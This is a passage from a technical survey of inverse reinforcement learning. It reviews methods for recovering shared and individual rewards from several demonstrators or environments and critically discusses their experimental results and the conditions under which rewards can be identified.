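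Bui and colleagues did not measure reward recovery. One could compute a team reward from Q_tot − γV_tot, but in general V_tot is not the soft value of Q_tot, so the learned policies may not be soft-optimal for that reward. Simple addition avoids this problem, though it led to worse imitation in the harder games.

### Players with different rewards

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) extends IQ-Learn to players whose interests partly conflict. In its method, MAMQL, each player's Q-function averages over the others' likely actions, as in the method of Reddy and colleagues, but the players are in a logit equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. With the others' policies fixed, IQ-Learn applies to one player at a time. IQ-Learn then gives only an average reward for each of the player's own actions, so a second step fits a full reward R_i(s,a)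 whose average over the others' actions matches that reward.

The second step has many solutions. On the one-lane bridge, the logit equilibrium has Dan going on 16% of mornings, and Carla's average gain from going is 2.36. Write x for her gain when Dan waits and y for her gain when he goes. The method then requires only that

0.84x + 0.16y = 2.36.

The true values, 3 and −1, satisfy this, but x = y = 2.36 also does, which would mean that Carla does not mind meeting Dan on the bridge. Averaging loses the information about their shared dislike of meeting, and only the penalty on the size of the rewards can distinguish between the solutions.

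Haynam and colleagues designed a game, Gems, that combines common and individual interests. Two players collect gems of their own colour, worth 1, or stand on purple gems at the same time, which gives each of them 6. They also used Overcooked, where two cooks make soup together, and a road junction with four cars. The average returns were as follows:

| Policies | Gems, per player | Overcooked | Junction |
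|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with everyone's actions as input | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn for each player separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.45 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL also needed 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, compared with 100,000 for MA-AIRL. In Gems, players trained by IQ-Learn with joint actions pursued only purple gems, while MAMQL's players also picked up gems of their own colour on the way to purple ones. Their behaviour therefore reproduced the balance between shared and individual interests.

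Haynam and colleagues measured reward recovery and report that MAMQL's mean squared error was 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. But squared error penalises harmless differences in scale, constants and shaping, and it can make an uninformative reward look good. The Overcooked experts delivered about 1.2 soups per 50-step episode, and each soup gave both cooks a reward of 10. A reward of zero everywhere would therefore have a mean squared error of only about 2.4 on their play.

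### Learning from recordings alone

MAMQL, like the adversarial methods, lets its learners play in a simulator during training. For animals, there is usually no accurate simulator. *MA-UITD* needs only the recordings, and it also handles continuous movements. It assumes that each player's reward depends on the state it reaches:

r_i(s′) = Φ(s′) · w_i

All players share the features Φ, and each player i has its own preference vector w_i. Sharing features is a weaker assumption than sharing a reward, because two opponents can give the same feature opposite weights. The method learns Φ from the data, so the individual entries of w_i have no fixed meaning.

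For each player, a network Ψ_i(s,a_i) predicts the discounted total of future features after action a_i, averaged over the others' behaviour. The player's Q-value is then Ψ_i · w_i. Training alternates between two goals:

- Demonstrated actions should have higher Q-values than alternative actions.
- Ψ_i at one step should equal the features of the next state plus γ times Ψ_i at the next step.

The average over the others' behaviour represents what player i expects them to do. In principle, this separates Dan's patience from his expectation that Carla will go. But the method assumes that players expect the others to behave as they do in the recordings, so if Dan misjudges Carla, his mistake distorts his inferred reward.

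The researchers compared the method with MA-AIRL and MAMQL in three simulated games: Spread, where two agents cover two landmarks; Push, where an adversary keeps another agent from a target; and a version of Gems in which half the demonstrations were cooperative and half competitive. The true returns with discrete actions were:

| Policies | Spread | Push, adversary | Push, target-seeker | Gems |
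|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −21.59 | 0.72 | −7.23 | 3.58 |
| MA-UITD | −21.85 | 0.59 | −7.32 | 2.95 |
| MAMQL | −28.10 | 0.47 | −7.44 | 2.59 |
| MA-AIRL | −22.14 | −0.04 | −7.89 | 0.52 |

MAMQL did worse than MA-AIRL in Spread, so dropping the discriminator does not guarantee better imitation. The researchers do not claim to find the true rewards, but they also measured how well the methods recovered them. MA-UITD's rewards correlated better with the true ones than the baselines' did in all three games. They tested only MA-UITD with continuous actions, where the linear correlation ranged from 0.34 for the adversary in Push to 0.83 in Spread. The rank correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40, which the researchers attribute to many steps having almost equal rewards.

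They then applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become the leader and the other the follower. Leaders' inferred rewards depended mostly on their own location, while followers valued being close to their partner more than leaders did (p = 0.026 at the distance tested).

Both mice earned their reward by arriving together, so they shared at least part of their goal. But the model adds separate terms for a mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them, and no such sum can exactly represent a reward for both being in the same zone. The follower's apparent preference for being near its partner may be a real individual reward, or it may be the model's best approximation of a mouse that wants the shared reward and has learned that its partner knows the way.

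## 2017 to 2025: Writing each reward as a shared part plus an individual part

MA-UITD gives each mouse its own weights on common features, so an analyst who wants the shared reward has to look for it afterwards. Other methods build the sum r_i = r_0 + b_i into the model and learn the two parts separately. This is much easier if the learner already knows one part.

### One unknown preference in many known tasks

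Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study one person who performs many tasks. In each task the person maximises

Y = θ* + R

where R is the task's own reward, which the learner knows, and θ* is an unknown reward that the person brings to every task. In their example of a self-driving car, R rewards parallel parking and θ* contains courtesy towards other road users. A car that pursued only R might park neatly and box in its neighbours.

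Here θ* corresponds to r_0 and R to b_i, with tasks in place of demonstrators. Since the learner knows R, it cannot shift reward from one term to the other. A single task leaves θ* ambiguous, but tasks with different R and environments can narrow it down. Amin and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the state, and prove that two candidates for θ* produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

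If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ* by binary search. Suppose that θ*(s) is between −1 and 1 for every state s, and that in every state the person can either stay forever or move to a reference state where the reward is 0. The person stays in state s if θ*(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. The learner starts with R(s) = 0. If the person stays, θ*(s) is between 0 and 1, and the next task sets R(s) to −0.5. Each demonstration shows what the person would do from every state, so it halves the range of possible values for all states at once. Seven demonstrations determine θ* to within 0.01, however many states there are.

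Usually the learner has to take the tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues then count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the learner's proposed policy would cost the person more than ε in average reward per step, with later steps discounted. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep an ellipsoid that contains all the remaining candidates for θ*, and act as if its centre were the true one.
2. After a mistake, ask the person to demonstrate the optimal policy. The centre ranked that policy too low, which rules out every candidate on one side of a cut through the centre.
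3. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible new ellipsoid.

Every mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed proportion, while a small region around θ* always survives. The learner therefore makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks follow, where d is the number of states other than the reference state. With 11 states and ε = 0.1, this allows about 1,065 mistakes, which is a lot for such a small problem. The bound covers the worst possible sequence of tasks, and Amin and colleagues also prove that such a sequence can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

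A learner can make few mistakes without having found θ*. If every task is the same, for example, it can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more about the person's preferences.

### One task, several strategies

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, object that in most real applications nobody knows the tasks' rewards. They consider a single task that people perform in different ways, and assume that both parts of the reward are unknown. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some rush to the net and others wait for their opponent to make an error. Their method, Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), models the total reward of someone using strategy i as

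R_i = R_0 + α_i R̃_i

where R_0 is the task reward, R̃_i is the strategy reward and α_i is a weight that the analyst sets. In the notation used so far, r_0 is R_0 and b_i is α_i R̃_i. Chen and colleagues assume that demonstrators care about the task more than about their strategy, so that everybody performs the task nearly optimally. The analyst also has to label each trajectory with its strategy.

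One neural network computes R_0 and a separate one computes each R̃_i. Each strategy also has a learner with policy π_i and an AIRL discriminator D_i, with the total reward R_i in place of f. The reward networks maximise

Σ_i ( E_demo[log D_i] + E_π[log(1 − D_i)] − α_i E[|R̃_i|] )

where the expectations are over strategy i's demonstrations and its learner's play. The first two terms are AIRL's objective, and the last is a penalty on the size of the strategy reward.

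Suppose 20 people balance a pendulum on a cart, and all of them want it upright. If each strategy network learned this goal separately, the penalty would count it 20 times, but the goal is not penalized in R_0. A preference for leaning left has to go into R̃_i, because in R_0 it would make the rewards of people who lean right fit worse. Of the many splits that fit the data equally well, the penalty selects the one with the smallest individual rewards.

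The choice of α_i should not affect which split is best, though it may affect how training proceeds. Chen and colleagues say that a strategy with a larger α_i has more influence on the total reward and therefore needs a stronger penalty, but α_i|R̃_i| equals |b_i|, so the two effects cancel.

They also considered training a separate network for each total reward R_i and penalising its distance from R_0. There, R_0 learns only through the penalty, and until it has learned something useful, it hinders the learning of all the other rewards. Writing R_i as a sum lets R_0 learn directly from every discriminator. Training goes through the strategies in turn and alternates, as in AIRL, between adjusting the rewards (here R̃_i and R_0 together) and improving the strategy's learner.

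MSRD leaves out AIRL's shaping term, so with perfect training it would split the logarithms of the policies into a shared part and individual parts.

### Pendulum, hopper and table tennis

Chen and colleagues tested MSRD with 20 strategies on the pendulum and two on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled. The pendulum's task reward was highest when it stood upright, and the hopper's task reward was its forward speed.

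To compare the learned task rewards with the true one, they used trajectories of varying quality from all the strategies. They compared the strategy rewards with the true preferences of the simulated demonstrators. The baselines were AIRL trained on everybody's data for the task reward, and AIRL trained on one strategy at a time for the strategy rewards. These are the correlations:

| Reward | Pendulum | Hopper |
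|---|---|---|
| Task, MSRD | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| Task, AIRL on pooled data | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Strategy, MSRD | 0.779 on average | 0.85 and 0.93 |
| Strategy, AIRL on each strategy | 0.635 on average | 0.80 and 0.82 |

On the pendulum, the learned task reward peaked when the pendulum was nearly upright. One strategy reward favoured leaning left and another leaning right, as their demonstrators did. Of the 20 strategy rewards, 16 scored the matching demonstrator highest.

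MSRD's experiments tested this kind of separation, which MA-AIRL's did not. But Chen and colleagues made the demonstrators by training policies on the task reward plus a weighted diversity reward, which encouraged each policy to behave differently from the others. The true rewards therefore had exactly the additive form that MSRD assumes. The results show that MSRD can recover such a sum, but not that people's rewards have this form.

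The correlations for the task reward also leave out one kind of error. Chen and colleagues rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1 within each strategy before comparing them. If the learned task reward had given every left-leaning trajectory ten extra points, the rescaling would have removed them, even though they would reflect an individual preference wrongly included in the shared reward.

The comparison of strategy rewards favours MSRD for another reason. AIRL trained on one strategy estimates the total reward, which includes the task reward, but Chen and colleagues compared this estimate with the diversity reward alone, so even a perfect estimate of the total would not score 1.

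They also had ten people teach a robot arm table tennis by moving it by hand. Each person demonstrated push, slice and topspin strokes with both forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90% successfully. Because the researchers told people which stroke to use, the three strategy rewards describe the strokes rather than the ten people's preferences.

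This experiment has no true reward to compare with, so Chen and colleagues edited nine recordings to make it appear that the ball was not returned successfully. The average task reward fell from 1.48 to 1.28, which suggests that it responds to what happens to the ball. However, AIRL trains a reward to be high on demonstrations and lower elsewhere, so an edit unrelated to success might also have lowered it.

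### New demonstrators without labels

MSRD needs all its demonstrations and their labels at the start. A household robot meets new people over time, and they do not announce their strategies. FLAIR, which Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022) present in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, tries to explain each new demonstration with strategies it has already learned:

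1. Try up to 2,000 random mixtures of the existing policies in a simulator. A mixture draws one action from each policy and performs their weighted average. Keep the mixture that visits the states most similar to those in the demonstration.
2. If the match is close enough, store the weights and stop searching.
3. Otherwise, train a new policy and reward on this demonstration with AIRL. If the new policy fits better than the best mixture, add it as a new strategy, with the demonstration as its pure example.
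4. Update the task reward and the strategy rewards with MSRD's objective, using the pure examples and one additional term.

Averaging actions works for only some behaviours. A mixture of topspin and slice looks like a push, a sensible stroke. But if Anna keeps to the left lane and Ben keeps to the right, an equal mixture of their strategies drives in the middle lane about 90% of the time. No such mixture can represent a driver who likes both outer lanes and avoids the middle, so FLAIR would have to learn a new strategy for that driver.

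The additional term, between-class discrimination, makes the strategy rewards more distinct. Write η_j(τ) for the total discounted reward that strategy j's network gives to trajectory τ, τ_j for that strategy's pure example, and w_ij for the weight of strategy j in demonstration i. The term penalises the squared difference between

exp(η_j(τ_i)) and w_ij exp(η_j(τ_j)).

Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues assume, rather than derive from the maximum entropy model, that a stroke whose actions are a weighted average of 70% topspin and 30% slice is 0.7 times as probable under the topspin reward as a pure topspin stroke, and 0.3 times as probable under the slice reward as a pure slice. In the maximum entropy model, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the mixed stroke's total topspin reward should be 0.36 lower than that of a pure topspin stroke, and its total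 slice reward should be 1.20 lower than that of a pure slice.

In a pendulum experiment, adding the term brought the strategy rewards much closer to the mixture weights and raised the policies' average return from −130 to −39. The task reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.954 without the term and 0.953 with it, so the term made the individual rewards more distinct but did not improve the shared one.

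Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues also compared FLAIR with MSRD on two new simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations each. The demonstrators again pursued a task reward plus a diversity reward. In the spacecraft landing task, the learned task reward's correlation with the true one was 0.614 for FLAIR, 0.586 for MSRD and 0.502 for pooled AIRL. In the two-legged walking task, the correlations were 0.582, 0.401 and 0.281. Even with the correct labels, MSRD did much worse here than in its original tests. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues note that high correlations are harder to reach in their versions of the tasks, because failed attempts continue and build up large negative rewards.

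FLAIR reuses policies by searching for a mixture of them, which took 77% fewer simulated episodes than training a policy to the same quality with AIRL. Some AIRL policies never reached that quality. In a larger test, FLAIR received 100 demonstrations, 95 of them random mixtures of the other five. Five strategies would therefore have been enough, but FLAIR created 17 for the pendulum, 10 for the spacecraft and 6 for the walking robot. As more demonstrations arrived, its policies continued to perform well, but the task reward became slightly less accurate.

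FLAIR's mixtures also did well with real people. The researchers trained a robot on four table-tennis strokes from one person, made 20 mixtures of them, and asked 28 other people to demonstrate their favourite stroke. Each participant then rated the mixture closest to their demonstration, the mixture furthest from it, and a policy trained only on their own demonstrations:

| Policy | Performing the task (out of 80) | Matching the person's style (out of 120) |
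|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Furthest mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

People preferred the closest mixture on both measures. Some called the policies trained from scratch "jerky", so part of the difference probably comes from smoother movement. The researchers trained all these policies by imitation, without inferring any reward. The ratings therefore support reusing policies, but provide no evidence about whether FLAIR can separate a shared reward from individual ones.

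### Demonstrators who do the task badly

MSRD and FLAIR both rely on demonstrators who are good at the task. If everybody makes the same mistakes, the shared reward will treat those mistakes as part of the goal. REPRESENT, a method by Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, tries to avoid this by making the behaviour worse on purpose and learning what gets lost. It has three phases:

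1. For each labelled strategy, fit an initial reward and policy with a version of AIRL. Then add different amounts of random noise to the policy's actions and record the resulting trajectories.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the amount of noise to the initial reward of the trajectories. The curve smooths out errors in that reward.
3. Train a task network and strategy networks so that R_0 + α_i R̃_i matches the curve. A trajectory's target depends on how much noise went into it, rather than on the initial reward it happened to receive.

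The loss in the third phase is a weighted sum of three terms, which measure how badly the total reward fits the curve, how large the strategy rewards are, and how poorly those rewards distinguish between strategies. MSRD also penalizes the size of the strategy rewards, and the third term comes from FLAIR.

Suppose a clumsy robot moves forward slowly, and even more slowly when we add noise to its actions. The fitted reward then rises with speed, and may keep rising at speeds that no demonstrator reached, so a policy trained on it can outperform the demonstrators. This works only if noise worsens the aspects of the behaviour that matter for the task. Adding noise would not reveal a mistake that becomes rarer when the robot acts more randomly.

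Xue and colleagues again generated demonstrators by combining a task reward with a diversity reward, but stopped training before the policies became good. They used two strategies for each of three simulated robots, and compared REPRESENT with MSRD and with self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), the method that the first two phases come from. For the task reward, they trained SSRR on the data from both strategies together. The correlations with the true task reward, averaged over five runs, were:

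| Learned reward | Hopper | Running robot | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, REPRESENT | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.999 |
| Task, MSRD | 0.551 | 0.709 | −0.303 |
| Task, SSRR | 0.578 | 0.821 | −0.269 |
| Strategy 1, REPRESENT | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.999 |
| Strategy 2, REPRESENT | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.999 |

MSRD's correlation on the hopper was 0.943 in its original test, so its task reward seems to depend heavily on good demonstrators. But the two experiments used different test trajectories, which may explain part of the drop. On the double pendulum, MSRD's results varied so much between runs that the negative average means little.

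The last two rows are not evidence that REPRESENT found the individual preferences, because Xue and colleagues compared the strategies' total rewards with the true task reward rather than the strategy rewards with the demonstrators' true preferences. If REPRESENT had set both strategy rewards to zero, both rows would be identical to the first, with scores that look just as good.

Training new policies on the learned rewards gives more information. Xue and colleagues measured how well these policies did on the hopper's true task reward, and repeated the test without some terms of the loss:

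| Method | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 1,198 | 1,588 | 1,393 on average |
| REPRESENT | 1,316 | 2,893 | 1,692 |
| REPRESENT without the size penalty | 1,090 | 2,269 | 1,785 |
| REPRESENT without the discrimination term | 1,214 | 2,000 | 1,633 |
| MSRD | 1,149 | 1,443 | – |

REPRESENT outperformed the demonstrators in every column, while MSRD stayed slightly below them. But if the learned task reward were correct, a policy trained on it alone should have done at least as well as one that also followed a strategy. It did much worse than the policy for strategy 2. Either some of the task reward ended up in that strategy's network, or training on the task reward got stuck at a poor policy. Removing the size penalty improved the policy trained on the task reward, although the penalty is meant to move what the strategies share into that reward.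 With the running robot, the policy trained on the task reward alone also did worse (3,540) than those trained on either strategy's total reward (3,930 and 3,861).

In a small test with human demonstrations, people used a keyboard to make a simulated robot arm move a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. Their average returns were −123 and −174, respectively. Policies trained on REPRESENT's total rewards scored −122 and −169, and the policy trained on the task reward alone scored −106. As expected, the shared reward seems to have captured the goal better than either demonstrated method did, though this is only one task.

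### Shared features with personal weights

Researchers who train language models face a similar problem when people disagree about which answers are good. They usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the soft choice rule with two options. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) write person i's reward for an answer as θ_i · ψ, where everyone shares the features ψ and θ_i contains that person's weights. With 4,096 raw features, 8 shared ones and 200 people, a linear version has about 34,000 numbers to learn, compared with 819,200 if each person has separate weights on all the raw features. Each new person adds only 8. To guarantee that the method learns useful features, Park and colleagues assume that people's weights vary in all 8 directions. Even then, the data determine the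 features only up to a rotation. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to demonstrations by building all the demonstrators' log-policies from a few common functions, so it has to solve for a reward only once per function instead of once per demonstrator.

As with MA-UITD, shared features alone do not give a shared reward. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes each person's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, which again gives r_0 + b_i. On artificial data with strong individual preferences, a person's own reward predicted their choices better than another person's did, by 40 percentage points on average. On two data sets of real people's choices, this advantage was about zero. In the one with more choices per person, setting all the personal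 deviations to zero changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the population term alone predicted choices about 3 points better than the original reward model.

The same work found an error behind some earlier evidence for personal weights. The published code for a similar method, LoRe, formatted preferred and rejected answers differently, so a model could tell them apart without learning anything about preferences. Correcting this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%. Eldagla and colleagues' method may miss preferences that are weak or that its features do not capture. When they added a strong artificial preference to one of the real data sets, the method found it, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

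## 2021 to 2022: When experts in different environments reveal a common reward

MSRD and its successors must both separate a shared reward from individual ones and deal with potential shaping. Shaping is easier to study if we set the individual rewards to zero and let the environments differ. Suppose two taxi drivers want the same things but work in cities with different road networks. The shaping term contains the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one city will usually affect it in the other.

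### Choosing the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner design the environments. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the demonstrator always acts optimally. In one example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to square x and passes square y on the way. It may value only x, or it may also value y a little. Suppose we move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent now goes to y, it must value y.

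A learner who can set any transition probabilities can find the whole reward function in two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and let the demonstrator choose between staying in one state of a pair and moving to the other. Each environment tests every pair at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best state otherwise. Use binary search to find the α at which the demonstrator is indifferent. This shows where the state's reward lies between the worst and the best.

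With 100 states, about 21 environments are enough to find every reward to within 1% of the range, up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

Usually the learner can only choose from a limited set of environments. In that case, Amin and Singh's method picks, at each step, the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most rewards. They tested this on simulated 10 × 10 mazes, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used only one maze had an average error of more than 5 on the square whose value it estimated least accurately.

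### Two environments and a rank test

Cao and colleagues showed that nobody needs to design the environments, because two given ones are often enough. They assume soft-optimal demonstrators with a known temperature τ. The formula for every reward that fits one demonstrator then applies to each of the two:

r(s,a) = τ log π_1(a|s) + v_1(s) − γ_1 Σ P_1(s′|s,a) v_1(s′)

r(s,a) = τ log π_2(a|s) + v_2(s) − γ_2 Σ P_2(s′|s,a) v_2(s′)

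Both lines describe the same reward, so we can subtract one from the other:

[ v_1(s) − γ_1 Σ P_1(s′|s,a) v_1(s′) ] − [ v_2(s) − γ_2 Σ P_2(s′|s,a) v_2(s′) ] = τ log( π_2(a|s) / π_1(a|s) )

The policies give the right-hand side. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the two environments **value-distinguishing** if the left-hand side is zero everywhere only when v_1 and v_2 are constant. In that case, if a common reward fits both policies, they determine it up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the condition in terms of shaping, requiring that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, be potential shaping in both environments.

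Cao and colleagues did not give a practical way to check this. Rolland and colleagues did, by writing the equations as a matrix. Let P_1^a be the n × n table of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment, let P_2^a be the same for the second, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write the block

[ I − γ_1 P_1^a , −(I − γ_2 P_2^a) ]

and stack the blocks for all k actions. The matrix has 2n columns, and its rank is the number of independent equations. The rank is at most 2n − 1, because the usual constant always remains free. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is **2n − 1**. One can then solve the equations for v_1 and put it into the first formula. With three demonstrators in three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

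They tried this on randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35, the required number, in all 100 runs. In a grid with 100 squares, two demonstrators were also enough when their moves went astray with different probabilities (0.2 and 0.4), or when they had the same probability but different discount factors. In both cases the method recovered the true reward up to a constant. These experiments confirm the algebra, but the analyst had the demonstrators' exact policies instead of recordings of their behavior.

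### The two-button machine again

The machine with the "hold" and "move" buttons is small enough to write out. Suppose two people use the same machine and differ only in their discount factors. The stacked matrix is:

| | v_1(A) | v_1(B) | v_2(A) | v_2(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in A | 1 − γ_1 | 0 | −(1 − γ_2) | 0 |
| Hold in B | 0 | 1 − γ_1 | 0 | −(1 − γ_2) |
| Move in A | 1 | −γ_1 | −1 | γ_2 |
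| Move in B | −γ_1 | 1 | γ_2 | −1 |

If the discount factors are equal, the last two columns repeat the first two with the opposite sign. The rank is then 2, and the second person adds no information. If the discount factors differ, the rank is 3, which is 2n − 1.

Let the first person have γ_1 = 0.9 and choose the button that leads to B 80% of the time, as before. Three rewards that explain this behaviour equally well make different predictions for someone with γ_2 = 0.5:

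| Reward | Chooses B, γ = 0.9 | Chooses B, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Likes certain button presses | 80% | 80% |
| Likes being in B | 80% | 68% |
| Large reward for leaving A, large penalty for returning | 80% | 99.5% |

For any reward that fits the first person, the second person's log odds of choosing B are

1.386 + (0.9 − γ_2) · (v_1(A) − v_1(B)).

If the second person chooses B 68% of the time, the log odds are 0.77. The difference v_1(A) − v_1(B) must then be −1.54, which leaves only the reward for being in B. Swapping the buttons' functions for the second person would also give rank 3, even with equal discount factors.

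The four equations have rank 3, so one is left over as a check. For any reward, the log odds of "hold" in A and in B add up to a number that doesn't depend on the discount factor. For the first person, this sum is zero, so someone who presses "hold" 90% of the time in both states cannot have the same reward. Passing the check does not prove that the reward is the same. The analyst also has to know the discount factors and temperatures. A person with γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1.8 who likes being in B would also choose B 68% of the time, so an impatient person and a careless one can look the same.

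When only the discount factors differ, Rolland and colleagues' condition requires every non-constant function of the next state to have an expected value that depends on the action in at least one state. Cao and colleagues had found the same condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator. In deterministic environments, the condition holds exactly when all the states are linked in the sense used by Fu and colleagues.

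A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues also studied a demonstrator who acts for a fixed number of steps, with an unchanging reward and a known final payoff. If the environment is varied enough, the way the policy changes as the deadline approaches determines the reward up to a constant. On the last press, someone who likes being in B has no reason to prefer either button, because the next state no longer matters, while someone who likes certain button presses still chooses them 80% of the time.

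### What no number of environments can reveal

Some rewards remain ambiguous however many demonstrators we observe. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. The weather is such a variable for a driver. If we add 5 to the reward for every action whenever it rains, nobody drives differently, because no action can start or stop the rain.

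This works in every environment, even if some are rainier than others. Write c for the bonus as a function of the weather. For each environment there is a function v of the weather alone that satisfies

v(weather) − γ E[ v(next weather) ] = c(weather),

because γ is below 1. The bonus is therefore potential shaping everywhere. It is harmless as long as the weather remains outside the driver's control, but it would matter if we wanted to predict whether she would move to a drier city.

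Knowing more about the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. When the reward is a weighted sum of d known, linearly independent features, Rolland and colleagues add d columns to the matrix for the unknown weights, and rows that require the reward to be such a sum. If some weighted sum of the features is a nonzero constant, the required rank is 2n + d − 1, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant. Otherwise, a rank of 2n + d determines the reward exactly.

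They tested this on a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. Its state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of exogenous productivity. With two firms whose productivity differed in volatility, the rank was 552, far below the required 799. The exogeneity of productivity explains only part of the shortfall. Capital responds to investment in the same way in both environments, so any shaping that depends only on capital also goes undetected.

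The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. The rank rose to 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. In this model, the features follow from the firm's accounts. There is no comparable list of what drivers care about, and if the features omit part of the true reward, the weights will be wrong however high the rank is.

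### Transfer without identification

Predicting behaviour in one new environment does not require the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with two demonstrators gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. This means that adding the third environment to the matrix must raise its rank by exactly n, the number of new unknowns. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits both demonstrators gives a worse policy in the third environment.

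The investment model passed this test. The two firms' behaviour was not enough to identify the reward, but rewards that fitted their behaviour also predicted how another firm with much more volatile productivity would behave (0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for the first two).

Rolland and colleagues also added wind to their grid. The wind's direction was random at each step and was included in the state, for a total of 400 states. Each demonstrator faced a different distribution of wind directions, and each additional one narrowed down the reward, up to the fourth. Because the wind is exogenous, full identification was impossible, and further demonstrators added nothing. With four or more demonstrators, the inferred reward also led to the right policy under new wind distributions. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number four is connected to the number of wind directions.

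When two experts in the same environment have different discount factors, the reward learned from them transfers to any other discount factor if some action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. This means that taking that action before or after any other gives the same probabilities of ending up in each state. An action that always leaves the state unchanged, like "hold", satisfies this condition. Without an action that commutes with all the others, transfer can fail, as Rolland and colleagues show with an example that has three states and two actions. A result of Skalse and Abate implies that with only one discount factor, even a "hold" action would not guarantee transfer.

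A learned reward may also transfer in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where a reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second may not.

### How different the environments must be

The rank test gives a yes or no answer, which can be misleading with real data. If the analyst estimates the transition probabilities from samples, small random errors can make two identical environments look different and raise the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore look at the matrix's second-smallest singular value, σ, which measures how close the matrix is to having a lower rank. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one (in spectral norm), the true environments pass the rank test whenever

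σ > ε √(2k) · max(γ_1, γ_2).

With five actions and discount factors of at most 0.9, σ has to exceed 2.85ε. Halving ε takes about four times as many samples.

Errors in the estimated policies cause a similar problem. On the two-button machine, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 give the same rank as 0.9 and 0.5. But to find v_1(A) − v_1(B), we divide the difference in log odds by the difference in discount factors. After 2,500 presses in one state, the log odds have a standard error of about 0.05. The resulting error in the value difference is 0.125 when γ_2 is 0.5 but 5 when γ_2 is 0.89, which makes the second estimate useless because the true difference is 1.54.

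Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the inferred reward has the wrong sign. The example has a good state and a bad one. In the first environment, the next state is bad 75% of the time whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, it is bad 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises this probability by a small amount β. The two environments together pass the rank test for any β above zero.

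With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a demonstrator at temperature 1 avoids the harmful action only 50.2% of the time. If the reward were reversed, it would avoid that action 49.8% of the time, and we would need roughly 50,000 choices in that state to distinguish the two cases. In a new environment where one action stays in the good state and the other leaves it, the demonstrator would stay about 66% of the time, while a policy trained on the reversed reward would stay 36% of the time.

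Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with an angle. The potential shaping functions of an environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. Two such subspaces always share the constant rewards, so the first of the "principal angles" between them is zero. The second angle, θ, is above zero exactly when the environments pass the rank test. If each demonstrator's recorded behaviour is within ε of optimal for the inferred reward, then a policy trained on that reward in any new environment loses at most

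C · ε / sin²(θ/2)

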